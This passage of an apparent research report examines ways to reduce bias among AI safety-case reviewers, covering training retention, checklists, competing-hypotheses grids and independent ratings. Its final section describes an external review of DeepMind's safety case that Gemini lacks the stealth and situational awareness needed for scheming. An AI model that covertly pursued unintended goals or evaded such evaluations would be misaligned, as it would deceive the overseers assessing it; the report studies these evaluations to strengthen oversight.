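The only test of far transfer was the car-racing case, and Sellier and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit had shrunk after six or seven weeks. Korteling and colleagues dismiss the result because the training transferred for only about 19% of students. They mistake a relative fall for a share of students, which was actually about 13%. But a change of that size might well justify an hour's training for people deciding whether to release dangerous models, so the lack of a second experiment is a stronger objection than the small share.

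They also offer a theory of why we should expect training to fail. They argue that many biases come from how the brain works as a network of neurons. Once a number like Heron's 12% has entered the network, it affects later judgements and nobody can delete it. On this view, people who do better after training have often learned a trick for a certain kind of question and otherwise think as they did before.

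This may be true of anchoring, but a trick can still be useful. If a reviewer remembers to ask how a model known to be dangerous scored on the same test, it hardly matters whether her brain has changed more deeply. The retention studies don't show whether she would remember, because nearly all of them test people with another questionnaire.

Few of the 12 articles tested anything like an ordinary office workshop. In one, by Lee and colleagues, 301 people learned about anchoring and representativeness from a slideshow lecture, a game or both. Only the combination reduced anchoring, and it was also the only format whose effects had not significantly declined after four weeks. In another, Aczel and colleagues taught some people the definitions of biases and strategies for avoiding them, and taught others to spot the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, only the training in spotting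 biases had any measurable effect, and only on a combined score for four statistical biases. There is therefore little evidence that a workshop of slides and definitions reduces bias even a month later.

The effects of a single session of a good game can last for weeks. According to Korteling and colleagues, players of the 30-minute game in *Serious Efforts at Bias Reduction* still showed less confirmation bias and a smaller fundamental attribution error after eight weeks, though the game never reduced their bias blind spot. But the advantage of games over videos may not last. In the second experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, two of three games outperformed a video on the day of training, but none did twelve weeks later.

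### What a second session adds

Clegg and colleagues randomly assigned students to play their puzzle game once, to play it twice, seven to ten days apart, or to watch a video. The first play averaged 43 minutes and the second 34. Of the 335 students, 199 took another test eight weeks after their last session.

A second session helped the gains against confirmation bias last, though its benefit did not show on the day of training. That day, students who had played twice had improved by 0.86 and those who had played once by 0.82. Eight weeks later, the improvement was still 0.90 for those who had played twice but only 0.31 for those who had played once, little better than the video group's 0.15. A company that tested its reviewers only at the end of each session would miss the benefit of the second one.

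Dunbar and colleagues had some players return to MACBETH after a week. In their first experiment, 411 of 508 people took the eight-week test. Those who had played twice averaged 14.7 out of 28, compared with 12.4 for those who had played once and 9.8 for those who had watched a video.

None of these studies had an untrained group, but in two of them the video had so little effect on confirmation bias that its viewers can reasonably stand in for one. The lead over the video group therefore gives a rough estimate of the retained share. The first three rows below are differences in d, and the last two are points on the MACBETH test.

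| Study | Sessions | Lead over video, just after | Lead at 8 weeks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and colleagues | One | 0.71 | 0.32 | 45% |
| Clegg and colleagues | One | 0.89 | 0.16 | 18% |
| Clegg and colleagues | Two | 0.93 | 0.75 | 81% |
| Dunbar and colleagues | One | 2.4 | 2.6 | 105% |
| Dunbar and colleagues | Two | 6.1 | 4.8 | 80% |

After one session, the estimates range from about 20% to 100%. The 100% estimate is the least reliable, because the video group was small and the initial lead of 2.4 points could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0 to 5. After two sessions, both estimates are about 80%, but this agreement may be partly luck, since neither experiment was large enough to measure these shares precisely.

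A second session did not always help. In Dunbar and colleagues' second experiment, people who played the game twice scored only about a point higher, on average across the tests, than those who played once. Veinott and colleagues tested repeated play of a different game and found no extra benefit, according to a summary by Korteling and colleagues.

An independent laboratory has also tested two sessions of Clegg's game, using questions the designers had never seen. Clegg and colleagues report that the laboratory's 53 players reduced their confirmation bias by 24% on the day and 33% after eight weeks, compared with 14% and 16% for 58 people who watched the video. The lasting effect is therefore less likely to be specific to the designers' test. However, the laboratory did not test people who played only one session, so it can't confirm that the repetition was responsible.

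Other biases responded differently:

- **Fundamental attribution error.** Clegg and colleagues found effects of 0.76 after two sessions and 0.62 after one, a difference that may be chance. Dunbar and colleagues found no benefit from repetition in either experiment.
- **Bias blind spot.** Clegg's figures were 0.28 after two sessions and 0.34 after one. In *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame*, two sessions had the better immediate result in the first experiment and one session had it in the second, and both differences had faded by eight weeks. The third experiment found no difference at all.
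- **Projection.** A later experiment by Clegg's group, in Korteling and colleagues' account, found that playing twice was the best way to reduce this bias after twelve weeks, although it had made no difference on the day.

Clegg and colleagues suggest that one session may have worked so well on the first two biases that there was little left to gain. This is plausible for the fundamental attribution error, but an effect of 0.34 on the bias blind spot leaves plenty of room for improvement. The biases may also require different amounts of skill. A player can avoid the fundamental attribution error mainly by remembering that circumstances matter, while avoiding confirmation bias requires her to work out what evidence would count against her view. That evidence is different every time, so learning to identify it probably takes more practice.

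### More time or another day

People who came for two sessions also trained for longer, so the extra time could explain their results. The evidence mostly suggests that the return visit mattered more. Dunbar and colleagues assigned players to either 30-minute or 60-minute sessions. In the first experiment, session length made almost no difference to confirmation bias after eight weeks (13.5 against 13.6), but coming back for a second session did. In the second experiment, two hour-long sessions worked best, so session length may matter when people return.

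Morewedge and colleagues report a similar result in a footnote. Half of the people who played *Missing* completed only the first of its three rounds, and the researchers found no significant difference in overall bias between them and those who finished the game, either the same day or two months later. That comparison combined three biases, so it could have missed a difference in one of them. Still, a company with two hours for training would probably do better to hold two one-hour sessions than a single two-hour session.

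Clegg and colleagues chose the gap between sessions based on research on other kinds of learning, which suggests that people remember best when the gap is 10% to 20% of the time for which they need to remember. That is about 6 to 11 days for eight weeks, and roughly 12 to 24 days for a four-month stay like that of Apollo's team. None of these experiments compared different gaps, so this is only a reasonable starting point.

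The company would also have to schedule the second session for everyone. Clegg and colleagues mention a study in which only 3% of the people offered an online refresher course in resuscitation opened the website.

### Sixteen months after a course

The study with the longest follow-up involved much more training. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students who took a one-term critical thinking course with 284 who took other introductory philosophy courses at the same university. Bishop's course taught five rules of reasoning, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone.

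The teacher first gave students an easy case, such as somebody who eats a chocolate bar, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Nearly everyone saw the mistake and agreed to the rule against it. For the rest of the term, he mixed in harder cases, such as whether capital punishment deters crime, in which students were tempted to forget the rule because they liked the conclusion. When they broke it, he reminded them of the easy case. He also taught them rhymes, including "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls."

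The course spent most of its time on noticing when a rule applies, with new cases every week, which a one-off workshop can't offer.

The researchers gave the students a set of facts and a conclusion, and asked how strong a reason the facts were to accept it, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). In one question, Moldova passes an anti-crime law, crime falls by 3% over two years, and the students are asked to judge the conclusion that the law worked. Before the course, both groups were far too easily convinced. Afterwards, the trained students were much harder to convince on four of the five rules. Both groups had done well from the start on the fifth, which concerned the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of luck to even out).

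Sixteen months later, 94 students, 28 from the course and 66 from the other classes, answered a new set of questions. Unlike the game experiments, this one has an untrained group at every stage, so we can use the published averages for those 94 students to calculate what share of the gain lasted.

| Rule | Gap just after the course | Gap 16 months later | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone | 1.94 | 1.59 | 82% |
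| Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression) | 2.82 | 1.07 | 38% |
| Ignore costs that nobody can recover (sunk costs) | 3.84 | 2.31 | 60% |
| Compare an option with its alternatives (opportunity costs) | 3.06 | 2.63 | 86% |

Safety reviewers need the regression rule, which was the rule people forgot most. Suppose Heron had scored an alarming 45% on its first run, and the developer reran the test because of that score and got 36%. Some of the fall could be chance, because an unusually high score is likely to be followed by a lower one even if the model hasn't changed. A reviewer who had forgotten the rule might attribute the fall to the developer's latest fix.

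These shares are rough. With only 28 trained students, the share for the causal rule could be anywhere from about 40% to 120%, even treating the first gap as exact. The later test also used different questions, which changed both groups' scores. On the causal rule, the trained students' score worsened considerably, from 2.32 to 3.39, and the retained share is high only because the untrained students also did worse on the new question. On sunk costs, the trained students did almost as well as before, but the untrained students did much better, so the gap narrowed. Comparing the groups is the right way to allow for differences in difficulty, but with only one question per rule, an odd question can change the result a lot.

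Three-quarters of the students did not return for the last test. The 28 who did seem fairly typical, since about the same proportion came back from each group and they had done about as well as their classmates just after the course. A more serious problem is that students chose their own courses. Those who sign up for critical thinking may be more willing to learn it, or may go on to take other classes that reinforce it. The groups started with similar scores, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

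Bishop and colleagues also included two questions in which the facts supported the conclusion, a check that most debiasing studies lack. Right after the course, the trained students had no general tendency to reject good arguments. Sixteen months later, they rated the two good arguments 0.5 and 0.7 points lower than the untrained students did. The differences and the group were small, but a company should watch for this effect, because a reviewer who has forgotten the rules and remembers only to be suspicious will hold back safe models.

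An earlier study by the same researchers, with 147 trained and 248 untrained students, found that the trained students still did better on the same four rules 19 weeks after the course. Neither study tested far transfer. The later questions had the same format as the earlier ones and came from the same researchers, one of whom had taught the course, so students had a strong hint about what to remember.

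### Training for a four-month stay

For a team like Apollo's, one good session at the start would probably still have some effect after two months, at least on questions like the ones in the training. For confirmation bias, though, the better-measured estimates suggest that more than half of the training's advantage over a video could be gone by week eight. The evidence justifies spending an hour or two on training, but not assuming that reviewers will be noticeably less biased when they write their conclusions in month four.

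A second session has the strongest support for the time it takes, which is about half an hour. In experiments by two research groups, it left people with less confirmation bias two months later. There is no similar evidence for repeating exercises on the bias blind spot, so the trainer could drop those from the second session and use the time for more problems about evidence.

The longest record of gains comes from a term-long course, but that course covered neither anchoring nor confirmation bias, and its success may depend on having rules that are simple to state and clearly right. Few employers would release their reviewers for a term. They could use the same method in less time by adding one short practice case to a weekly meeting and varying the error so that reviewers don't know which one to look for. The forecasting tournaments offer some indirect support for this, since the trained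 forecasters who stayed ahead for months were making real forecasts throughout.

The timing of the training could also matter as much as the amount. If the team held its second session in the week before it began writing its conclusions, it would not need to know which pattern of forgetting is correct.

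## Checklists and structured analysis methods

Training relies on reviewers to remember what they learned and change how they work. A company can rely less on their memories by adding debiasing steps to the review itself. Even a reviewer who has never heard of anchoring then goes through the step meant to counter it, though she still has to carry out that step properly.

Procedures for countering bias come in roughly three kinds. A bias checklist contains questions about reviewers' own thinking, such as "What if I am wrong?" A content checklist lists what they should examine, for example whether the testers gave the model more than one attempt at each task. The third kind controls the order in which people form judgements. A company might have reviewers write down their ratings before they discuss a case, or withhold the developer's conclusion until each reviewer has reached her own.

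Checklists owe much of their reputation to aviation and surgery, where they mostly stop people from skipping steps. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, says that successful medical checklists name very specific tasks, such as washing one's hands with soap. These checklists help people who have the right plan but might forget part of it. But a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis and reads "What else can it be?" on a checklist has to re-examine her own reasoning with no hint of what she missed.

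Safety reviewers can make both kinds of error. A checklist could easily catch that nobody has checked whether the tested version of Heron is the one the developer wants to release. It is much harder to write a checklist question that stops a reviewer from reading too much into the 12%.

### Checklists that name biases

The most striking result for a bias checklist comes from a small Malaysian trial of TWED, a set of four prompts for doctors. T stands for threat (could this patient lose their life or a limb?), W for "What if I am wrong? What else could it be?", E for whether the evidence is sufficient, and D for dispositional factors such as tiredness or a chaotic ward. Chew, Durning and van Merriënboer (2016), in *Teaching metacognition in clinical decision-making using a novel mnemonic checklist*, compared 21 medical students who had attended a 90-minute tutorial on biases and the checklist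 with 19 who had not. The trained students averaged 18.5 marks out of 50 on five cases, and the others averaged 12.5.

With the published standard deviations, that is a d of about 1.6, larger than almost any effect of the games. It probably overstates how much diagnosis improved. The researchers did not randomise individual students, and the test rewarded students for thinking of a second, more serious diagnosis, which is what the T and the W prompt people to do. The trained students may simply have known better what the markers wanted.

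A second trial, which used a different test, found a much smaller benefit. Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017), in *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, gave 48 students a two-hour tutorial and told them to use the TWED checklist as often as they could during a two-week hospital rotation. The students then had 30 minutes to judge how new facts should change their plans for ten patients. Markers scored the answers by how closely they matched those of ten experienced emergency doctors. The median score was 18.65 out of 30 for these students and 18.15 for 40 students without the tutorial, a difference that may be due to chance.

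Chew and colleagues then split the test in two. The TWED group was ahead by 9.15 to 8.18 out of 15 in the first half, but slightly behind in the second. Some students said they had spent so long on the early cases that they had to rush the rest. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the test was split only after a disappointing overall result. A reviewer with a deadline could likewise apply the checklist carefully to the first few claims in a safety case and rush through the last ones.

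In O'Sullivan and Schofield's trial, software made one group of clinicians complete a checklist after every case. The checklist was called SLOW, an acronym for its four prompts, which included "what if the opposite is true?" Clinicians who used it got an average of 2.8 of ten cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. The checklist group took only slightly longer, a difference that may be due to chance, so the researchers wondered whether some people had just clicked through. About three-quarters of the volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving only 76 participants, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

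In separate interviews, doctors who tried SLOW while thinking aloud liked it and felt it made them more careful. A company that judged its review form by asking reviewers whether they found it helpful could easily keep a form that has no effect.

### Checklists that name things to examine

Content checklists have a somewhat better record. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, found 14 tests of whether a checklist improved diagnosis, of which seven were positive, six negative and one mixed. Checklists that told doctors to do something, such as measure a particular interval on a heart tracing, reduced errors in five of seven tests. Those aimed at doctors' thinking did so in four of ten. (Some checklists did both.)

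Four of the five studies that compared the same people before and after using a checklist found a benefit. Randomised trials are better experiments, but only two of the six found one. These numbers are too small to settle much. One of the two successful trials tested a content checklist for reading chest X-rays. People using the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities on X-rays that had several, compared with 41.9% for people without it.

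Two experiments compared bias checklists directly with content checklists. AHRQ describes the first, in which 188 Japanese medical students diagnosed five written cases, then reconsidered them with each type of checklist in turn. The content checklist, a list of possible diagnoses, improved accuracy more in either order. Students who used the bias checklist first went from 60% correct to 62%, then to 67% with the content checklist. Those who used the content checklist first went from 53% to 59%, then to 60% with the bias checklist. But the researchers assigned students by university, not at random, and no group reconsidered the cases without a checklist, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The content checklist also made students less accurate on the easy cases.

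The second comparison, *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, 2019), tested both types on doctors reading heart tracings. Neither reduced errors overall, though they may have helped beginners. The bias checklist did not help even on cases where the researchers had planted a bias. The study had only 40 junior doctors and 21 cardiology fellows, so it could have missed small effects. But it also did not reproduce the result of an earlier study listed by AHRQ, in which a content checklist for heart tracings seemed to cut errors from an average of 1.04 to 0.39.

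### When the right answer is not on the list

A content checklist may help only with the problems its writers thought of. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested this on 90 medical students in Berlin, who each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathing difficulties. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for only half of their cases. The researchers had warned them that the list might be incomplete.

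| What students received | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| An instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| The instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| The instruction and a list without it | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The list helped a great deal when it contained the answer. When it didn't, accuracy was six points lower than with no list, though that difference may be due to chance. The instruction to consider alternatives had little effect by itself, which is consistent with the bias checklist results.

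From these figures one can work out how complete a list has to be to improve accuracy on average. If q is the share of cases in which the list contains the answer, then the list helps when

0.75q + 0.43(1 − q) > 0.49

which is true when q is above about 19%. A checklist of known faults in tests of AI models could therefore be worth having even if it missed most of the faults that reviewers meet, assuming that the Berlin results carry over to such a different task.

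The confidence figures are more worrying. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis were correct 43% of the time but had an average confidence of 68, a gap of 25 points. Without a list, the gap was only about 10 points. A reviewer who has checked Heron's file against 17 known faults and found none may likewise feel sure that the test was sound, even if it has a fault that isn't on the list. The danger grows as a list ages, because new models can fail tests in new ways. Adding a blank line for unlisted faults may not fix this, because Kämmer and colleagues told students to add their own ideas and the students were still overconfident.

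Almost all of this evidence comes from written or simulated cases. In one trial that AHRQ lists, primary care doctors used a checklist of diagnoses with real patients, and the checklist made no significant difference.

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) found that the tools improved accuracy slightly on average across 29 experiments with 2,732 medical students and professionals. Without the three studies that had first trained people with the tool, the effect was g = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29), and no type of tool did significantly better than another. By the same calculation as for training, a randomly chosen doctor with a tool would outperform one without it about 56% of the time.

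### Scoring evidence against every hypothesis

Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed it to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side. She then works along each row, checking whether the evidence is consistent with each explanation. She sets aside evidence that fits all of them equally well, because it can't help her choose. Finally, she prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.

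For Heron, the columns might be "lacks the ability" and "has the ability, but the test failed to bring it out". To fill in the row for the 12% score, a reviewer would have to judge how likely that score was under each explanation, so the method looks well suited to safety cases.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did not work as hoped with intelligence analysts. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts to use ACH or not on a task with a statistically correct answer. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. They were also less likely to use base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with.

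Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, had already reported on the same experiment. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts with no method. They were also less coherent, meaning they more often broke basic rules of probability, such as that the chances of all the possibilities should add up to 100%. Because the two papers describe one experiment, they shouldn't count as two separate failures. But Whitesmith (2019) also found, in a different experiment, that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias on an intelligence problem.

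The grid's design may explain some of this, because it has no natural place for base rates. Suppose a low score is 1.8 times as likely if Heron lacks the ability as if it has it (0.9 against 0.5, the more careful reviewer's figures from earlier). After seeing a low score, she should be 88% sure that Heron lacks the ability if four in five comparable models lack it, but only 31% sure if one in five do. The row for the 12% would look the same in both cases.

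The grid also makes it easy to count the same evidence several times. Suppose the developer ran the test three times with the same clumsy prompts and got a low score each time. The reviewer enters three rows, and all of them seem to favour the developer's claim. If she starts at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and treats the runs as independent, the odds become

4 × 1.8³ ≈ 23 to 1, or about 96%

But if the prompts would have held back a capable model in every run, the second and third runs tell her almost nothing new, and the odds should be

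4 × 1.8 ≈ 7 to 1, or about 88%

A board that requires 95% would release the model because of the repeated rows. Safety cases often contain several results from the same test set-up, so this mistake is a serious risk.

The method may still be worth pursuing. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that earlier tests gave people numerical evidence and let them assume it was perfectly accurate. Much of a safety case doesn't rest on evidence like that, and a grid could be more useful for finding gaps in an argument than for calculating a probability. A reviewer could use it to generate defeaters and do the arithmetic separately.

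### Judging before hearing other people's judgements

Simple arithmetic helped the analysts more than Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. The analysts only had to write down their answers separately, without learning anything new or thinking differently.

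Averaging works best when people make different mistakes, so reviewers should rate a case before they discuss it. Suppose five reviewers estimate the chance that Heron is dangerous, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of their average is 10 / √5, or about 4.5 points. Now suppose the first reviewer speaks up, and each of the other four moves halfway towards her number. Her estimate then has a weight of 0.6 in the average, and the others have 0.1 each:

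10 × √(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) ≈ 6.3 points

The five-person panel is now only as accurate as two and a half independent reviewers. Even independent ratings do not remove errors that all five reviewers share.

Withholding the developer's conclusion is meant to prevent one source of shared error. Tung and Melchiorre describe a medical equivalent, exposure control, in which a doctor forms her own impression before hearing a colleague's diagnosis, but they say few studies have investigated it. The best evidence from AI is still only suggestive. Ten people in Recchia's experiment never saw the model's answer, and their results were mixed.

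Hiding the conclusion of a safety case would also be hard, because the document is built around it. Somebody would have to prepare a separate file with the test design, the prompts and the records of attempts. Reviewers would still know that a developer who submits a case wants approval, but they wouldn't know the score or the developer's explanation of it, and they could commit in writing to what would count as a good test. This takes little more than an extra day or two, so a company could reasonably try it without waiting for better evidence.

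### The same checklist in Toronto and Tanzania

The surgical safety checklist is the best-known example of a procedure that seemed to work very well at first but later disappointed. Surgical teams stop at three points in an operation to check details such as the patient's identity, the site of the cut and whether any sponges are missing. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries, including Canada and Tanzania, introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

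Hospitals almost everywhere in Ontario, Canada, then adopted such checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) covers more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and after each hospital started using a checklist.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
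| Eight hospitals, 2009 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2014 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a slight rise in the odds of death to a fall of about a fifth. The checklist may therefore have saved some lives, but it is very unlikely to have cut the odds of death by nearly half.

Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, argued that the most likely explanation was that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. The hospitals had reported using it in nearly every operation, but the government was pressing them to do so, and staff could fill in the form without stopping to talk. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had volunteered, and the researchers helped them introduce the checklist.

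There are other explanations. Even before the checklist, Ontario's patients were less likely to die than the 2009 study's patients were after it, so there was less room for improvement. Three months may also have been too short for teams to change their habits. And the 2009 study had no comparison hospitals, so some of its improvement may have come from the attention staff received or from other changes made at the same time.

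If Leape is right, an AI company will gain little by simply ordering its reviewers to complete a form, and it should spend time introducing the form and watching how people use it. If Ontario's hospitals were already doing most of what the checklist required, even perfect use wouldn't have helped much. AI safety review is much younger than surgery and its reviewers probably still miss more basic steps, which is a reason to expect a checklist to help more there.

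### Training compared with procedure

Nobody seems to have tested whether companies do better by training their reviewers or by changing their procedures. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. It separated debiasing, which requires the decision-maker to think differently, from choice architecture, which changes how a decision or its information is presented. By its count, 32 experiments tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined them. None compared the two directly.

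Although a bias checklist is a procedure rather than training, it is closer to debiasing in this scheme because the reviewer still has to do the thinking. This may be why bias checklists have such a poor record. They remind the reviewer to check for bias, but she still has to work out what she has missed, which is harder.

Fasolo and colleagues argue that pure choice architecture suits decisions where somebody already knows the best option and can make it easier to choose, for example by enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. They expect debiasing to be more useful when a decision is complex and uncertain and the best answer is not yet known, as in a safety review. No one can make the right verdict on Heron the default, because no one knows it before the review. A company can make "not approved" the default, as the presumption that a system is unsafe already does, but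 this protects only against approving an unsafe system.

Methods that set the order of judgement avoid this limitation, since a company can collect independent ratings without knowing the correct ones. But only two of the 100 experiments involved group decisions, and both tested debiasing, so the review provides no evidence on how a panel should organise its discussion.

The average effects also don't show whether training or reasoning tools work better. The 0.26 for training and the 0.20 for tools are too close to tell apart, and they measure different things. Most of the training studies tested whether people still gave biased answers, while the tool studies tested whether doctors got the diagnosis right. Since a company wants correct verdicts and not just less biased test answers, the smaller effect may be worth at least as much.

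The main advantage of a procedure should be that it lasts. A form doesn't depend on reviewers remembering their training, and it remains in place when a team like Apollo's leaves after four months and new reviewers arrive. Fasolo and colleagues suggest that organisations with high staff turnover would do better to change the decision setting than to train people who will soon leave. But none of the studies they reviewed measured how long the benefits of such changes last in an organisation.

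The gains from a checklist could shrink as filling it in becomes routine, and nobody may notice, because a form full of stock answers looks as complete as a thoughtful one. People may also stop using the checklist. Tung and Melchiorre found only one hospital study of whether doctors used a diagnostic checklist in practice. The doctors in that study seldom used it, although they had praised it.

Forgetting and habitual box-ticking need different remedies. A second training session can restore a fading skill, but having reviewers fill in the same form more often would probably make the box-ticking worse. A better remedy would be a short form that asks for facts a reviewer can find only by opening the file, such as the number of attempts the testers allowed at each task. A company could also read a sample of completed forms every few months and rewrite any question that keeps getting the same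 answer regardless of the safety case.

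## What structured review of an AI safety case has shown

The checklist trials come from hospitals and classrooms, but one team has reviewed a real AI safety case, which Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the review step by step. Six people each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. Stephen Barrett led the team and had also led the 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases.

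DeepMind made an inability argument, like the one for Heron, that Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning that it knows and can use facts about itself and its surroundings. It then argued that Gemini lacks at least one of these, because it did poorly on tasks designed to stand in for real scheming.

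The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They thought the case presented its structure and weaknesses more clearly than most public justifications for releasing a model, but concluded that it had important gaps.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

The team used a method called Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed it partly because they had seen ordinary safety cases work poorly for systems built with machine learning. It keeps the usual tree of claims, arguments and evidence but has stricter rules for how they connect.

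In many safety cases, the sub-claims make the claim above them only likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to guarantee it wherever possible. Heron's two sub-claims, about known techniques and new kinds of attack, could both be true and its top claim still false if there is a third way to give serious help. The developer therefore has to add and support a claim that there is no third way, which gives the reviewer a specific claim to question.

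The method also requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how probable the evidence e would be if the claim c were true, and how probable it would be if c were false (written ¬c). One measure they describe is

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

This weight is near 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. The reviewer described earlier thought that Heron would score low 90% of the time if it were harmless and 10% of the time if it were dangerous, so the 12% has a weight of 0.8 for her. When she raises the 10% to 50%, the weight falls to 0.4 / 1.4, or about 0.29. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise against calculating such numbers, and think that rough judgements such as "low" and "high" already bring most people a real benefit.

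Finally, reviewers search for two types of defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the link between the evidence and the claim, as when the testers allow only one attempt at each task. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of Heron breaking into a well-defended network. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires that, before a case is finished, somebody has either refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby say this part of the method is meant to combat complacency and confirmation bias.

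There is little evidence that it does so. Bloomfield and Rushby mention "some success" in training groups of engineers and managers in their 2020 paper, but give no measurements. Bloomfield also co-wrote the DeepMind review, so the review is a demonstration by people who favour the method, not an independent test.

### From the first reading to the counter-cases

The team began with background reading on safety cases and Assurance 2.0. Barrett and colleagues propose a workshop for future teams new to this work. An outside expert would go through earlier reviews, and the team would then practise on a small safety case that another team had already reviewed and compare its results with that team's. This resembles the practice with feedback that worked best in the debiasing trials, but it would teach people how to analyse a safety case and need not mention bias.

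Next, each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then started the structured analysis, which took six weeks.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They found no definition of "severe harm", so they wrote their own: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Two members then each took one branch of the argument, looked for faults in every step and criticised the other's work. They noticed, for example, that DeepMind described the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm in its summary but wrote in its diagram that the model "could not" cause it. They also found evidence attached directly to claims with no argument in between, the same fault that Feakins and colleagues found in the published cyber template.

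This search found 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted, a good record for a developer reviewing its own work. But DeepMind did not estimate how much risk those ten left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Listing doubts is evidently easier than letting them change the conclusion, as we would expect from the experiments on considering the opposite.

DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples, much as solving Wason's four-card task requires turning over the card that could break the rule. They found one in the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million computers although nobody had hidden anything.

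The reviewers' other main example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a bad software release. That loss is less than half of the $1 billion threshold they had set. The CrowdStrike example is enough to make their point, since one estimate put losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. But the mistake shows that people looking for counterexamples can accept a weak one too easily.

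Two members assessed how much each test result supported DeepMind's claims. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini did badly at these tasks, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They described the strength of support in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective.

They also found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model has to realise it must change a configuration file to finish its task, so they counted about three distinct tests. Counting all eleven would be the same mistake, on a larger scale, as entering one result in several rows of the grid for Heron. If a model is 1.5 times as likely to fail each test when it lacks the ability as when it has it, failing eleven independent tests turns even odds into about 86 to 1 that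 it lacks the ability, but failing three gives only 3.4 to 1.

The two members valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they said its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it only if time permits. Their assessment is consistent with the mixed results for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts answer a similar question.

**Counter-cases.** A counter-case is a structured argument against the safety case. The team brainstormed several and developed three. In the first, they argued that DeepMind's tests could not establish that the model lacked the abilities; in the second, that DeepMind had not shown human oversight to be good enough; and in the third, that testing a product is insufficient without checks on the organisation that builds it. In all three, they aimed to show that the safety case did not justify its conclusion,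 not that Gemini would do harm.

### What the reviewers noticed at first sight

Barrett and colleagues report the result most relevant to workshops in an appendix. The reviewers had finished reading about the method only a week before they first read DeepMind's case, but their notes from that first reading, at least when pooled, already contained many of the concerns they later worked out in detail. How much each reviewer noticed was clearly related to their experience with AI, tests of AI models and safety assurance.

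No similar team reviewed the case without doing the reading, and no member of this team read it both before and after preparing. These six people might have seen just as much without any preparation, so the result doesn't show that a little preparation helps a lot. Using the structured method can't explain the concerns they raised before they used it, although learning about it might have shown them what to look for.

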